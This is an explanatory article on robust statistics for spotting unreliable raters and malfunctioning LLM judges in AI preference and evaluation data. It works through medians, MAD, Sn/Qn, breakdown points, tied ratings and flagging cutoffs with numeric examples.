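# Robust statistics for detecting unreliable raters in AI training data

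## Where the ratings come from and how they go wrong

Robust statistics studies estimates that stay close to the right value when part of the data does not follow the expected pattern. The classic example is a laboratory reading that someone has written down wrongly. The same problem arises in AI because developers train and evaluate systems on judgements pooled from many people and, increasingly, from other AI systems. Some of those judgements are worthless, as when a crowd worker clicks through a task without reading it, or a language model used as a grader returns text from which the software cannot extract a grade. Robust estimates let developers pool the judgements without much damage from the bad ones. Developers can also compare individual judgements with these estimates to find out where the bad ones came from.

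A *source* is anything that supplies ratings or labels, whether a person, a contractor's team, or a language model. A source is *unreliable* when its answers do not reflect the quantity it was asked to judge, whether because of carelessness, malfunction or intent.

### Sources, items and the cells between them

The data form a table with one row for each source and one column for each item. An item might be a chatbot's answer to a question, or a pair of answers to the same question. Each cell holds one source's rating of one item or is empty.

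In a table with a row for each rater and a column for each item, most cells are empty. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used over 6,400 people to rate more than 40,000 pairs of chatbot answers, and required three to five people for each pair. Each column therefore has at most five entries in more than 6,400 rows, which is under one cell in a thousand. Full tables exist, but they are small. In DICES-350, a collection of judgements on harmful language, 123 people each rated all 350 items, for 43,050 ratings. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) used it to study the filtering of bad annotators. Empty cells matter because the natural way to check one rater against another is to compare them on items that both have rated. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) used roughly 1,000 annotators, engaged through a contractor, and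 any small group of them rarely had items in common.

A filled cell can hold one or more scores, a class label such as "harmful" or "harmless", or a choice between two answers. The HelpSteer2 annotators gave each answer five scores from 0 to 4, for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. HelpSteer3-Preference records a choice between two answers as a number from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with the code −100 for "neither response is valid". A rating can also come from an *LLM judge*, a large language model that scores or compares the outputs of AI systems. The judge receives the item with written marking instructions and replies in text, and a small program called a parser then extracts the scores.

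Such tables have two main uses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a *reward model*, usually a language model modified to output a single number, to score the answers people preferred more highly. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well. In evaluation, developers use the pooled ratings directly as the grade. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), describes the human feedback in RLHF as noisy, subjective and heterogeneous, though only some of this is anyone's fault.

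### Kinds of failure

Researchers do not agree on what a "spammer" is. In *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, Raykar and Yu (2012) had in mind someone who assigns labels at random, perhaps without looking at the item, or a bot that pretends to be a person. Other researchers cited by Fleisig and colleagues expect spammers to repeat patterns, since repeating an answer is the quickest way through a paid task, and the real spammers who can be identified do tend to repeat themselves. Raykar and Yu's formal definition covers both kinds, because under it an annotator is a spammer if the probability of giving each label is the same whatever the true label is. Someone who tosses a coin meets that condition, and so does someone who answers "no" every time.

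Other raters respond to the item but still rate it wrongly. Some are too harsh or too lenient by a roughly constant amount. Some invert their answers, out of malice or because they have misread which end of the scale is which. Inverted answers carry as much information as correct ones, and Raykar and Yu point out that an analyst who detects the inversion can flip the labels back. Several accounts may also give the same wrong answers, either by agreement or because one person operates them all.

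LLM judges share some failures with human raters and have others of their own. *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026), a study of panels of LLM judges, lists judges that score everything near the maximum and judges that give mirror-image scores, as some human raters do. It also lists a mechanical failure, in which a judge refuses to answer or returns malformed output and the parser may fall back on a fixed value, typically zero on every attribute. The table then records a missing rating as the worst possible one. Any numeric code that stands for something other than a rating can cause the same kind of error. If two annotators choose 2 and a third enters −100 for "neither response is valid", averaging all three gives −32 on a scale that ends at −3. Wang and colleagues avoid this in HelpSteer3-Preference by removing every pair that received the code.

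Whether a failure does lasting harm to an average depends on whether it is noise or bias. Suppose that N honest raters score an item whose true value is y, and that each is off by an independent error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The average of their scores then has a standard deviation of σ/√N. With σ = 10 points, a hundred raters bring the typical error down to 1 point. Now let a share ε of the ratings come from somewhere else, with a mean of m in place of y. The expected average becomes

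y + ε(m − y),

and N has dropped out of the formula. Collecting more ratings of the same mixture gives a more precise estimate of the wrong number. Applied to an item that deserves 80 on a scale from 0 to 100, with a tenth of the ratings bad, the formula gives the following.

| Kind of failure | Mean of the bad ratings (m) | Shift of the average |
|---|---|---|
| Honest but imprecise scoring | 80 | 0 |
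| Random clicking, uniform over the scale | 50 | −3 |
| The same answer every time, here 100 | 100 | +2 |
| Constant harsh shift of 20 points | 60 | −2 |
| Inverted answers | 20 | −6 |
| Coordinated answers, here 10 | 10 | −7 |
| Parsing failure recorded as zero | 0 | −8 |

Only the first row is noise in the full sense. Random clicking does average out, but to the middle of the scale, so it pulls the ratings of good items down and those of bad items up. Only items that belong in the middle are unaffected.

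A constant shift in a rater's scores does less harm than its place in the table suggests. If a harsh rater scores every item, all the averages drop equally and the ranking of the items stays the same. If the rater scores only some of the items, only those averages drop, which can change the ranking. Each HelpSteer2 annotator rated both answers to a prompt one after the other, so a truly constant shift cancels out in the difference between the two scores.

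Even when raters are honest, their errors average out only if the errors are independent. Language-model judges trained on overlapping text tend to make the same mistakes. If each judge's error has variance σ² and every pair of errors has correlation γ, the variance of the panel's average never falls below γσ², however many judges are added.

Acharya and colleagues go further, proving that contamination can bias the average by an *unbounded* amount, whatever the size of the panel. Their proof assumes that a bad judge can return any number, which is realistic when a parser can pass on values from outside the scale, as they note can happen. If the software rejects such values, the bias is at most ε times the width of the scale. On a 100-point scale, a tenth of bad ratings can then shift the average by at most 10 points, which is still a lot when the systems being compared differ by two or three.

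### The contamination model

The usual mathematical description of a partly bad pool goes back to Peter Huber, whose 1964 paper, reprinted as Huber (1992), *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, treats the problem of finding the centre of a contaminated normal distribution. It reads

G = (1 − ε)F + εH.

G is the distribution of the ratings the developer receives. F is the distribution of honest ratings; its centre is the value the developer wants, and its spread comes from ordinary error and honest differences of opinion. H is the distribution of all other ratings. The *contaminating fraction* ε is the share of ratings that come from H. Under the formula, each rating is drawn from H with probability ε and from F otherwise, and the developer doesn't see which distribution it came from.

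Hubert, Raymaekers and Rousseeuw (2026) stress in *Cellwise Outliers* that the model assumes nothing about H. This makes it useful, because every failure in the table above corresponds to a particular choice of H, as does any mixture of them or an attack that nobody has thought of yet. With a guarantee that holds for all H, the developer doesn't have to guess how the bad sources behave. However, the model normally requires ε to be below one half. Above that, the bad ratings can form a majority that imitates an honest one, and no one can tell from the ratings alone which group is which.

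Under Huber's model, the number of bad ratings is random. *Lecture Notes* (2019), a course on robust learning theory, also describes a version that fixes this number in advance. The two versions hardly differ with thousands of ratings, but the difference matters with three ratings per item. If each rating is independently bad with probability ε = 0.2, bad ratings outnumber honest ones on about 10% of the items (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104), even though four in five ratings across the whole table are sound.

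### A bad row or a bad cell

The symbol ε can mean a share of sources or a share of ratings. If the coin is tossed once for each source, a bad source's entire row is bad, and ε is the share of sources that are bad. If it is tossed separately for each cell, ε is the share of ratings that are bad, and an otherwise good source can have a few bad entries. Someone who never reads the instructions produces a bad row. An LLM judge whose output occasionally fails to parse produces a good row with some bad cells. Acharya and colleagues model this by giving each judge its own failure rate and drawing failures independently for each evaluation.

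Confusing isolated bad ratings with bad raters can ruin an analysis. If each cell is independently bad with probability ε, the probability that a row of d entries contains at least one bad cell is 1 − (1 − ε)^d. For ε = 0.05, Hubert and colleagues calculate that this probability is 51% at 14 entries and 97% at 70. So if one rating in twenty is a slip and each rater has supplied 70 ratings, discarding every rater with a slip removes nearly all of them. Methods that treat whole rows as good or bad need at least half of the rows to be entirely clean, and here only about 3% are.

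The opposite mismatch is also easy to produce, because fast workers submit more ratings. If 10 of 100 raters are spammers and each submits ten times as many ratings as an honest rater, the spammers supply 100 of every 190 ratings, or 53%. An analyst who is told that 10% of raters are spammers, and pools the ratings without regard to who gave them, is using data that comes mostly from spammers.

Hubert and colleagues also describe a model that allows for bad rows, bad cells and missing cells. Each cell has three yes-or-no variables for whether its whole row is bad, whether the cell itself is bad, and whether anyone filled it in. The simplest version treats missing cells as random, which is doubtful when workers choose their own tasks.

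### Pooling and detection

A developer may want a good pooled value for each item despite the bad sources, or may want to know which sources are bad. People often treat these two tasks as one. *Lecture Notes* presents them as the two main challenges of robust statistics, to "resist" outliers and to "detect" them.

A single unreliable rater can shift the ordinary mean. If nine raters give an item 70 and a tenth gives it 20, the mean is (9 × 70 + 20)/10 = 65, which is 5 points lower than if the tenth rater had agreed with the others. The median, the middle value of the sorted ratings, is still 70.

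The choice between the mean and the median matters in practice. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of how well language models conduct legal consultations, uses the median of three LLM judges' scores, so if one judge is unusually strict or lenient, the result stays within the range of the other two. A comparison over 168,383 sets of three scores found that on the two parts of the marking scheme that require the most professional judgement, more than half of the results would change by over 0.05 if the mean replaced the median. The comparison had no correct scores to check against, so it doesn't show which method is more accurate.

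Taking the median doesn't identify bad sources, which may be fine for grading one model's answers. Detection becomes necessary when the organiser plans to act on individual sources. Raykar and Yu mention withholding payment from spammers and giving bonuses to good annotators. The contractor for HelpSteer2 removed the work of annotators whom it deemed "untrusted" or who consistently disagreed with others, and about half of all the annotations were gone after all rounds of filtering. Filtering on that scale needs a sound standard for judging sources. One option is to mix in *gold items*, whose right answers the organiser already knows, and score each source on those. But gold items cost money to prepare, and matters of taste may have no right answer. Without gold items, the standard has to come from the pool's own ratings, including those from bad sources.

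Bad sources can distort the standard used to judge all sources, which can lead to two errors. *Masking* occurs when this distortion hides the bad sources, and *swamping* occurs when it makes honest sources look bad.

Rousseeuw and Hubert (2017), in *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics*, give an example of masking. Five measurements of a length have a mean of 6.29. When the fourth, 6.31, is misrecorded as 63.1, the mean rises to 17.65. A common test computes each value's z-score, its distance from the mean divided by the standard deviation, and flags anything beyond 2.5. The misrecorded value's z-score is only 1.79, because the error also pulls the mean towards it and increases the standard deviation from 0.035 to 25.41. A larger error would not be flagged either, because the largest possible z-score among n values is (n − 1)/√n, which is 1.79 for five values. This test therefore cannot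 flag any rater on an item with fewer than nine ratings.

The ten raters above can also illustrate swamping. Their mean is 65, so a rule that flags everyone more than 4 points from the mean flags all nine raters who gave 70, along with the one who gave 20.

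## The median, the MAD and their breakdown points

A robust z-score guards against masking and swamping by replacing the mean with the median and, usually, the standard deviation with the *median absolute deviation* (MAD).

### How to compute them

The median is the middle rating, or the average of the middle two when there is an even number. The MAD is the median of the ratings' distances from their median, ignoring sign:

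MAD = median of |xᵢ − median(x)|.

Suppose seven raters score an answer 62, 65, 66, 68, 70, 71 and 74 out of 100. The median is 68. The distances from 68 are 6, 3, 2, 0, 2, 3 and 6, and their median is 3, so the MAD is 3.

The MAD is usually smaller than the standard deviation because only about half of the ratings lie within one MAD of the median. In a normal distribution, half of all values lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the centre (0.6745 is the upper quartile of the standard normal distribution), so multiplying the MAD by 1/0.6745 = 1.4826 gives an estimate of the standard deviation. For the seven scores, this estimate is 4.45, compared with an ordinary standard deviation of 4.04. If honest ratings are far from normally distributed, the scaled MAD still measures their spread but no longer estimates the standard deviation.

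### Replacing good ratings with bad ones

If a faulty parser replaces the three highest scores with 1000, the sorted ratings are 62, 65, 66, 68, 1000, 1000 and 1000, and the median is still 68. If the parser replaces the three lowest scores instead, the ratings are 68, 70, 71, 74 and three 1000s. The median is then 74, which is 6 points too high but still a score that an honest rater gave. The MAD is 6 in both cases, twice its original value. The mean is 466 in the first case and 469 in the second. If the parser replaces a fourth score, the median becomes 1000, whichever four it replaces.

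The *breakdown point* of an estimate is the smallest fraction of the ratings that must be bad before the estimate can be arbitrarily wrong. For the median of seven ratings it is 4/7, and for n ratings it is ⌊(n + 1)/2⌋/n, where the brackets mean rounding down. *Robust Statistics* (Rousseeuw, 2019) and *The Breakdown Point* (Davies and Gather, 2007) use this definition. Others, including *Robust statistics* (Loh, 2023), report the largest fraction that the estimate can withstand, which is 3/7 here. The two definitions always differ by one rating. This hardly matters in a large pool, but for three ratings the median's breakdown point is 2/3 under the first definition and 1/3 under the second.

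By this formula, the median of three or four ratings withstands one bad rating, and the median of five withstands two. With four ratings, two bad ones can move the average of the middle two to any value. Buying a fourth rating for every item therefore makes the median more precise but gives no extra protection against bad ratings.

If the software rejects values from outside the scale, the median is "arbitrarily wrong", and so breaks down, when the bad ratings can push it to either end of the scale, whatever the honest raters thought.

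### Why one half is the limit

The median stays between the lowest and highest honest ratings as long as more than half of the ratings are honest. With seven ratings, for example, the median can exceed the highest honest rating only if at least four ratings do, which can't happen if only three are bad. The same argument applies at the lower end.

No other *equivariant* estimator can do better. An equivariant estimator moves with the data, so if every rater adds 10 points, the estimate also rises by 10 points. To see why one half is the limit, suppose an equivariant estimator never moves by more than 50 points when three out of six ratings are bad. Let the honest scores be 62, 65, 66, 70, 71 and 74, and let E be the estimate from them.

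1. Add 1000 to the last three scores, which gives 62, 65, 66, 1070, 1071 and 1074. Only three ratings have changed, so the new estimate must be within 50 points of E.
2. Subtract 1000 from all six of these, which gives −938, −935, −934, 70, 71 and 74. Compared with the honest scores, again only three ratings have changed, so this estimate must also be within 50 points of E.
3. The second set is the first set moved down by 1000, so the two estimates must differ by exactly 1000. But two numbers within 50 points of E can differ by at most 100.

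The claim is therefore false. Replacing 50 with a larger number doesn't make it true, because the shift of 1000 can be made larger too. In both sets, half of the ratings agree with one answer and half with another answer 1000 points away, so we can't tell from the ratings alone which half is honest. Davies and Gather's general proof has the same structure.

The proof relies on equivariance, and Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and Groups*, stress how much depends on it. An estimator that always returns 50 is not equivariant, and it has a breakdown point of 1 even though it is useless. They also note that prior knowledge of the range in which the true value lies can give a breakdown point of 1, because the estimator can then resist bad ratings by using information that did not come from the ratings.

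### What robustness costs in precision

A single bad rating can ruin the mean or the standard deviation, so their breakdown point is 1/n, which goes to 0 as the pool grows. The *trimmed mean* discards a fixed share of the ratings at each end and averages the rest. Its breakdown point is the share discarded per end, which puts it between the mean and the median. If an analyst drops the lowest and the highest of the seven scores, one rating of 1000 does no harm. If two ratings are 1000, only one is dropped, and the remaining five scores average about 254. The *interquartile range*, the distance between the lower and upper quartiles, has a breakdown point of 25%, because a quarter of the ratings, if bad, can move one of the quartiles arbitrarily far.

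The median and the MAD resist bad ratings, but they are less precise than the mean and the standard deviation when all the ratings are good. Statisticians measure this loss by *efficiency*, which is the variance of the best available estimate on clean normal data divided by the variance of the estimate being judged. The median's efficiency is 2/π, or about 64%, so the median of 100 honest ratings is about as precise as the mean of 64. The MAD's efficiency relative to the standard deviation is only 37%.

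| Estimate | What it measures | Breakdown point in a large pool | Efficiency on clean normal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Centre | 0 | 100% |
| Trimmed mean | Centre | Share trimmed per end | Between 64% and 100% |
| Median | Centre | 50% | 64% |
| Standard deviation | Spread | 0 | 100% |
| Interquartile range | Spread | 25% | 37% |
| MAD | Spread | 50% | 37% |
| Sn | Spread | 50% | 58% |
| Qn | Spread | 50% | 82% |

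The loss is modest in practice for the median, whose 64% efficiency makes its typical error about 25% larger than the mean's. The loss is more serious for the MAD, which is a rather uncertain basis for judging raters when it is calculated from only 20 ratings. By the large-sample formulas, with 20 honest ratings the standard deviation is typically off by about 16% of its true value and the scaled MAD by about 26%.

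The scaled MAD is also too small on average when an item has few ratings. In *Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators*, Park, Kim and Wang (2019) found by simulation that it is about 18% too low on average for samples of five normal values, and they provide correction factors for each sample size. Without the correction, honest raters on an item with five ratings look more extreme than they are.

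An estimator can have a breakdown point of 50% without losing this much precision. Huber's estimator of the centre is the value at which the deviations add up to zero after each is limited to at most b in either direction. Ratings near the centre therefore count as they do in the mean, but each distant one has a limited effect. Rousseeuw gives an efficiency of 95% when b is 1.345 standard deviations, and the breakdown point is still 50%. In practice the analyst doesn't know the standard deviation and needs a robust estimate of it, such as the scaled MAD. The largest shift that bad ratings can cause is still smaller for the median than for any other equivariant estimate.

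That advantage doesn't show up in the breakdown point, which is the same for both estimators. Loh calls the breakdown point "a very rough notion" because it takes no account of the distribution of the data. It gives the fraction of contaminated data at which an estimate becomes worthless, but not the size of the error at smaller fractions.

### Sn and Qn

In 1993 Peter Rousseeuw and Christophe Croux proposed two measures of spread that are more precise than the MAD and have the same breakdown point. Both use the distances between pairs of ratings, so neither requires an estimate of the centre.

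For *Sn*, the analyst finds each rating's median distance to the others, then takes the median of those medians:

Sn = 1.1926 × medianᵢ { medianⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| }.

Each inner median includes the score's zero distance to itself. When n is even, the inner median is the higher of the two middle values and the outer median is the lower. For the seven scores, the inner medians are 6, 3, 4, 3, 4, 3 and 6. The median of these is 4, so Sn = 4.77.

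For *Qn*, the analyst lists the distances between all pairs of ratings and takes the k-th smallest:

Qn is 2.2191 times the k-th smallest of the pairwise distances |xᵢ − xⱼ| with i < j, where k = h(h − 1)/2 and h = ⌊n/2⌋ + 1.

In a large pool, about a quarter of all pairs are closer together than this distance. Seven scores make 21 pairs, with h = 4 and k = 6. The sixth smallest distance is 3, which gives Qn = 6.66. Some descriptions give the constant as 2.2219. According to R Documentation's *Qn*, that value needed correcting, but the difference is only about 0.1%.

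Like the MAD, Sn and Qn need a correction factor in small samples, and statistical software usually applies one to them. SAS Institute's *MAD Function* (1999) gives results for the values 3, 4, 7, 8, 10, 949 and 951, where the last two are clearly outliers. The scaled MAD is 5.93, the corrected Sn is 7.14 and the corrected Qn is 5.71, while the standard deviation is 460.

Qn is a good choice when an analyst has only a few dozen sources and their scores are finely graded, because the MAD discards much of the information in a small pool. Sn and Qn also suit skewed scores, such as when most raters score a good answer near 95 and a few score it much lower. The MAD treats distances above and below the median alike, which is natural only if the honest scores are roughly symmetric. But a z-score based on Sn or Qn still allows the same distance above the median as below it, so it can still flag honest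 raters in the long tail.

The MAD is the simplest of the three to compute and explain. R Documentation's *Sn* describes the MAD as the "most robust" of them, despite its low efficiency. Its imprecision matters less with hundreds of sources.

### Explosion and implosion

An estimate of the centre fails by moving too far up or down. An estimate of spread can fail by growing without limit (*explosion*) or by shrinking to zero (*implosion*). A z-score divides by the spread, so explosion makes every z-score small and masks the bad raters. Implosion gives even small disagreements enormous z-scores, so honest raters are wrongly flagged, which is called *swamping*.

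Park and colleagues show how explosion affects the standard deviation. They simulated ten groups of five normal values with a true standard deviation of 1, then added a growing error to one of the fifty values. They estimated three times the standard deviation by averaging the ten groups' results. The estimate based on ordinary standard deviations was 0.9 too high with an error of 10 and 6.3 too high with an error of 50. The estimate based on the MAD was about 0.4 too low in both cases, mostly because of the small-sample bias that the correction factors remove.

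The MAD explodes only if at least half of the ratings are bad. If four of the seven scores become 1000, 2000, 3000 and 4000, the median is 1000 and the MAD is 938. But if all four bad scores are 1000, the MAD is 0 because the bad raters agree perfectly, and the three honest raters appear to be the outliers.

Implosion can also happen while honest ratings are in the majority. If three of the seven raters are bad and all answer 68, matching the honest rater who gave 68, then four of the seven scores are identical and the MAD is zero. Davies and Gather count implosion as breakdown, so when no two honest ratings are equal, they put the MAD's breakdown point at ⌊n/2⌋/n, which is 3/7 here. Park and colleagues' definition covers only explosion, so they give the MAD the same breakdown point as the median.

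### Tied ratings

Implosion is common on short scales. Suppose five honest raters give an answer 4, 4, 4, 3 and 5 on a five-point scale. The median is 4, the distances from it are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, and the MAD is 0. Every z-score then involves division by zero and is undefined. Software often returns infinity for the 3 and the 5, so a rule that flags large z-scores flags two raters who differ from the majority by one point.

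The MAD is zero whenever more than half of the ratings are identical, so it fails on the items where raters agree most. Suppose each of five honest raters independently answers 4 with probability 0.6, and 3 or 5 with probability 0.2 each. On about 80% of items, at least three of them will give the same answer, and the MAD will be zero. Collecting many more ratings makes a zero MAD almost certain, because the share of 4s approaches 60%.

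Ties lower the MAD's breakdown point even before they make the MAD zero. Davies and Gather give an example with eleven values, five of which are 1.3. Changing one more value to 1.3 makes the MAD zero, so its breakdown point is 1/11. In a large pool, the MAD's breakdown point is one half minus the share of ratings at the most common value. If 40% of honest ratings are 4s, replacing about a tenth of all ratings with 4s brings the MAD to zero. A few raters who click 4 on every item can cause this without intending to deceive.

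Sn and Qn are also zero for 4, 4, 4, 3, 5. Some other measures of spread stay above zero, such as the average distance from the median, multiplied by 1.2533 to match the standard deviation of normal data. The R package described in CRAN's *Introduction to robscale* uses this scaled average as a fallback when the MAD implodes, but the average has a breakdown point of only 1/n.

Another option is a modified MAD that Davies and Gather proposed for tied data. The ordinary MAD is the distance from the median that covers half of the ratings. The modified version must cover a share of (1 + Δ)/2, where Δ is the share of ratings at the most common value within that distance. For the ratings 4, 4, 4, 3, 5, Δ is 3/5, so the distance must cover 4/5 of them, and the modified MAD is 1. It has the highest breakdown point that any equivariant measure of spread can have on tied data, but that maximum can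 be very low. If four of five ratings are identical, it is 1/5, so one bad rating can make the measure break down.

A third repair is to set a minimum spread, such as 0.5 points. The table shows the absolute z-score of the lowest rating under each of the three repairs, for sets of five ratings. The modified MAD is multiplied by 1.4826, like the ordinary one.

| Ratings | Floor of 0.5 | Average distance | Modified MAD |
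|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4, 3, 5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| 4, 4, 4, 4, 3 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| 4, 4, 4, 4, 1 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 0.7 |

When four ratings are identical and a fifth differs, only the floor gives the fifth a higher z-score for being 3 points away than for being 1 point away. With the other two measures, the odd rating determines the spread, so its z-score is the same at any distance. The floor works because it adds outside information about how much honest raters normally differ, which the analyst has to supply. Rounding to whole points alone produces a standard deviation of about 0.29, but honest raters differ by more than that, and how much more depends on the task. Wherever the MAD is zero, the rule in effect flags anyone more than a fixed number of points from the median, and the floor determines that number.

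A fourth repair is to average each rater's distance from the item medians over all the items the rater scored, and then compute the median and MAD of these averages across raters. An average over 50 items can take many more values than a single five-point rating, so ties are rare. This method requires each rater to have scored many items, and it can hide faults that affect only some items. Being 3 points off on 5 of 50 items adds only 0.3 points to a rater's average. A single bad cell can also distort the average. If the code −100 remains in the data for an item whose median is 2, it adds about 2 points to the rater's average over 50 items, and may make an otherwise careful rater look like the worst in the pool.

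## From a table of ratings to a flagged rater

Any honest rater can be far from the median on one item, so an analyst has to look at everything that a rater has submitted. For numerical ratings, the usual procedure has five steps:

1. Find the median rating of each item.
2. Subtract it from each rating of that item. The difference is the rating's *residual*.
3. Summarise each rater's residuals in a few numbers.
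4. Convert each number to a robust z-score by comparing it with the same number for the other raters.
5. Flag the raters whose z-scores lie beyond a cutoff.

### Residuals

Subtracting the median removes the item's quality from the rating, so a rater who happened to receive mostly bad answers doesn't look harsh.

The median is usually better calculated without the rating being checked. If three raters give an item 60, 70 and 90, the one who gave 70 has a residual of zero only because that rating is the median. The median of the other two ratings is 75, which gives a more informative residual of −5. If all three raters are equally likely to be in the middle, including the rating being checked makes a third of each rater's residuals zero.

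With only three ratings per item, leaving out a rater's own score lets a single bad rating distort the median, because the median of the remaining two is just their mean. Suppose two honest raters give 70 and 72, and a parser records a third rating as 0. The median of all three is 70, so the first rater's residual is 0. If we leave out that rater's score, the median is 36 and the residual is 34. With four or more ratings per item, a single bad one can't pull the median outside the range of the other remaining ratings. With three, the distortion is tolerable if each rater has scored many items and few of those items contain a bad rating.

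Residuals also depend on who else rated the item. In a sparse table, a rater who mostly shares items with harsh colleagues looks generous. The analyst can correct for this by subtracting each rater's median residual from that rater's scores, recomputing the item medians, and repeating until the values barely change. Statisticians call this *median polish*.

### Severity, scatter and correlation

Three summary statistics cover most kinds of rater failure. *Severity* is the median of a rater's residuals, negative for a harsh rater and positive for a generous one. *Scatter* is the median absolute deviation (MAD) of the residuals. The third is the correlation between the rater's scores and the medians of the other raters' scores.

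The table shows them applied to six invented raters who scored the same five items out of 100. The medians of the other raters' scores for these items are 40, 55, 60, 75 and 90.

| Rater | Scores | Severity | Scatter | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 42, 54, 63, 74, 88 | −1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Harsh by 20 points | 20, 35, 40, 55, 70 | −20 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Inverted | 60, 45, 40, 25, 10 | −20 | 30 | −1.00 |
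| Always 70 | 70, 70, 70, 70, 70 | 10 | 15 | Undefined |
| Random | 85, 10, 50, 95, 30 | −10 | 35 | −0.18 |
| One parsing failure | 40, 55, 0, 75, 90 | 0 | 0 | 0.64 |

Severity detects the harsh rater, whom the other two summaries miss completely, but it is a poor measure of errors that go in both directions. The inverted rater has a severity of −20 only because most of these items are above the middle of the scale. If the items were spread evenly around 50, that rater's severity would be zero.

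Scatter catches random and inverted answers. It catches a constant answer only if the items differ in quality. If every item in the batch deserved between 65 and 75, the rater who always answers 70 would look like one of the best.

Correlation distinguishes inverted answers, which an analyst can flip back, from random ones, which are useless. It is undefined for a rater who gives every item the same score, because the formula divides by the spread of the rater's scores. Software may then return a missing value, which a rule that flags correlations below some threshold would miss, so constant answers need a separate check.

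Severity and scatter miss the parsing failure because they use medians, which change little when only a minority of a rater's items contain errors. The correlation fell to 0.64 here only because the failure affected one item in five. The simplest remedy is to add a fourth summary, the share of a rater's residuals that exceed a fixed distance. None of the four summaries will reveal a rater who answers carefully except on a handful of chosen items.

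Very high and very low severities are both suspicious, but scatter and correlation are usually suspicious in only one direction. Scatter can't go below zero and tends to have a long upper tail, so taking logarithms before computing z-scores makes the rule flag fewer honest raters.

### Comparing the raters

Suppose nine raters have scored many items on a five-point scale, and their severities are

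−0.3, −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 1.5 and 1.7.

The last two raters are clearly more generous than the others. Their z-scores depend on which centre and spread the analyst uses.

| Method | Centre | Spread | z-score of 1.5 | z-score of 1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean and standard deviation | 0.32 | 0.74 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Median and scaled MAD | 0 | 0.297 | 5.1 | 5.7 |

The mean and standard deviation flag neither rater at any common cutoff, an effect called masking. The two raters pull the mean towards themselves and more than quadruple the standard deviation, from 0.17 for the other seven raters alone. The median and the MAD barely change when the two are included, and no other rater has a robust z-score above about 1.

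Ordinary z-scores would not have flagged these raters even if their behaviour had been more extreme. Unlike a robust z-score, an ordinary one cannot exceed (n − 1)/√n, where n is the number of raters. That limit is 2.67 for nine raters and 2.85 for ten, so a rule that flags raters beyond three standard deviations cannot flag anyone in a pool of ten or fewer. The limit is lower still when two raters share the same extreme severity. In a pool of nine it is 1.76 for each of them, and the pool needs at least 16 raters before either can pass a cutoff of 2.5.

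### The cutoffs 2.5, 3 and 3.5

The rule that flags anything more than a chosen number of scaled MADs from the median is named after the Swiss statistician Frank Hampel. One version puts the limit at 5.2 unscaled MADs, which is about 3.5 scaled ones. Boris Iglewicz and David Hoaglin recommended 3.5 in 1993 for what they named the *modified z-score*,

M = 0.6745 × (x − median) / MAD.

This is the robust z-score in another form, since 0.6745 is 1/1.4826. The cutoff of 3 is the three-standard-deviation rule with robust estimates. Rousseeuw and Hubert use a cutoff of 2.5 for both ordinary and robust z-scores.

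All three cutoffs come from the normal distribution and convention, not from studies of raters. Each flags a predictable number of honest raters if those raters' severities are normally distributed and the median and MAD are accurate.

| Cutoff | Honest raters flagged per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 2.5 | 12 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 3.5 | 0.5 |

The right cutoff depends on what happens to a flagged rater. Suppose that a pool of 1,000 contains 20 bad raters, all with scores beyond any of the cutoffs. At 2.5, the rule flags these 20 and about 12 honest raters, so more than a third of the flagged raters are honest. That is acceptable if someone will review the flagged raters' work, but not if the system automatically withholds their pay. At 3.5, the rule will probably flag no honest raters, but it would miss a bad rater with a z-score of 3.

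Real false-alarm rates are usually higher than these. Testing severity, scatter and correlation separately can triple the number of false alarms. The MAD is also imprecise in small pools. If it comes out a quarter too low, a nominal cutoff of 3 is really 2.25 and flags about 24 honest raters per 1,000 instead of 3. But when a large share of the pool is bad, the MAD is inflated, and even a cutoff of 2.5 misses bad raters.

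### Raters with few items

A severity based on ten items is much less certain than one based on a hundred. If s is the standard deviation of a rater's individual residuals, the median of n residuals has a variance of about 1.57s²/n. Honest raters also differ in their true severity, with a standard deviation τ. The limit for a rater with n items should therefore be about

k × √(τ² + 1.57s²/n),

where k is the cutoff.

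If τ = 3 points, s = 10 points and k = 3, the limit is about 10 points for a rater with 100 items and about 15 for a rater with 10. An analyst who used the 10-point limit for everyone would flag about 4% of honest raters with 10 items and 0.2% of those with 100. Most of the false alarms would be new and occasional workers. The analyst can estimate s from the typical scatter and τ from the raters with the most items.

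Scatter has the same problem. *A Simple Model for Subject Behavior in Subjective Experiments* (Li, Bampis and colleagues, 2020) gives a 95% confidence interval for a rater's standard deviation that narrows as the rater scores more items. By the paper's formula, the interval around a measured value of 1.0 runs from 0.70 to 1.75 after ten items, and from 0.88 to 1.16 after a hundred.

Correlations are even less reliable over a few items. If scores are roughly normal, about 7% of raters who score at random will reach a correlation of 0.75 or more on five items, but almost none will on twenty. Many analysts therefore do not judge raters who have scored fewer than a set number of items.

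### One pass or repeated deletion

Some analysts remove the flagged raters, recompute the centre and spread, and flag again until no rater is beyond the cutoff. This is meant to undo masking, since removing the worst rater should expose the next one.

Removing flagged raters and repeating the test often fails with the mean and standard deviation. In the nine-rater example, a cutoff of 2.5 flags nobody on the first pass, so there is no second pass. If the last severity were 17 instead of 1.7, its z-score would be 2.65 and the first pass would remove that rater. But the highest possible z-score among the remaining eight raters is 2.47, so the rater at 1.5 would still not be flagged. The median and the MAD flag both raters in a single pass in either version.

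Repeating the process also removes more honest raters, because each deletion shrinks the spread and moves the limit closer to the remaining raters. In a very large pool of honest raters with normally distributed severities, one pass at two standard deviations removes about 5%, while repeating until no one else is flagged removes about 15%. At a cutoff of 2.5, repetition raises the loss from 1.2% to 1.9%, or from 1.2% to 1.4% if the analyst uses the median and the MAD.

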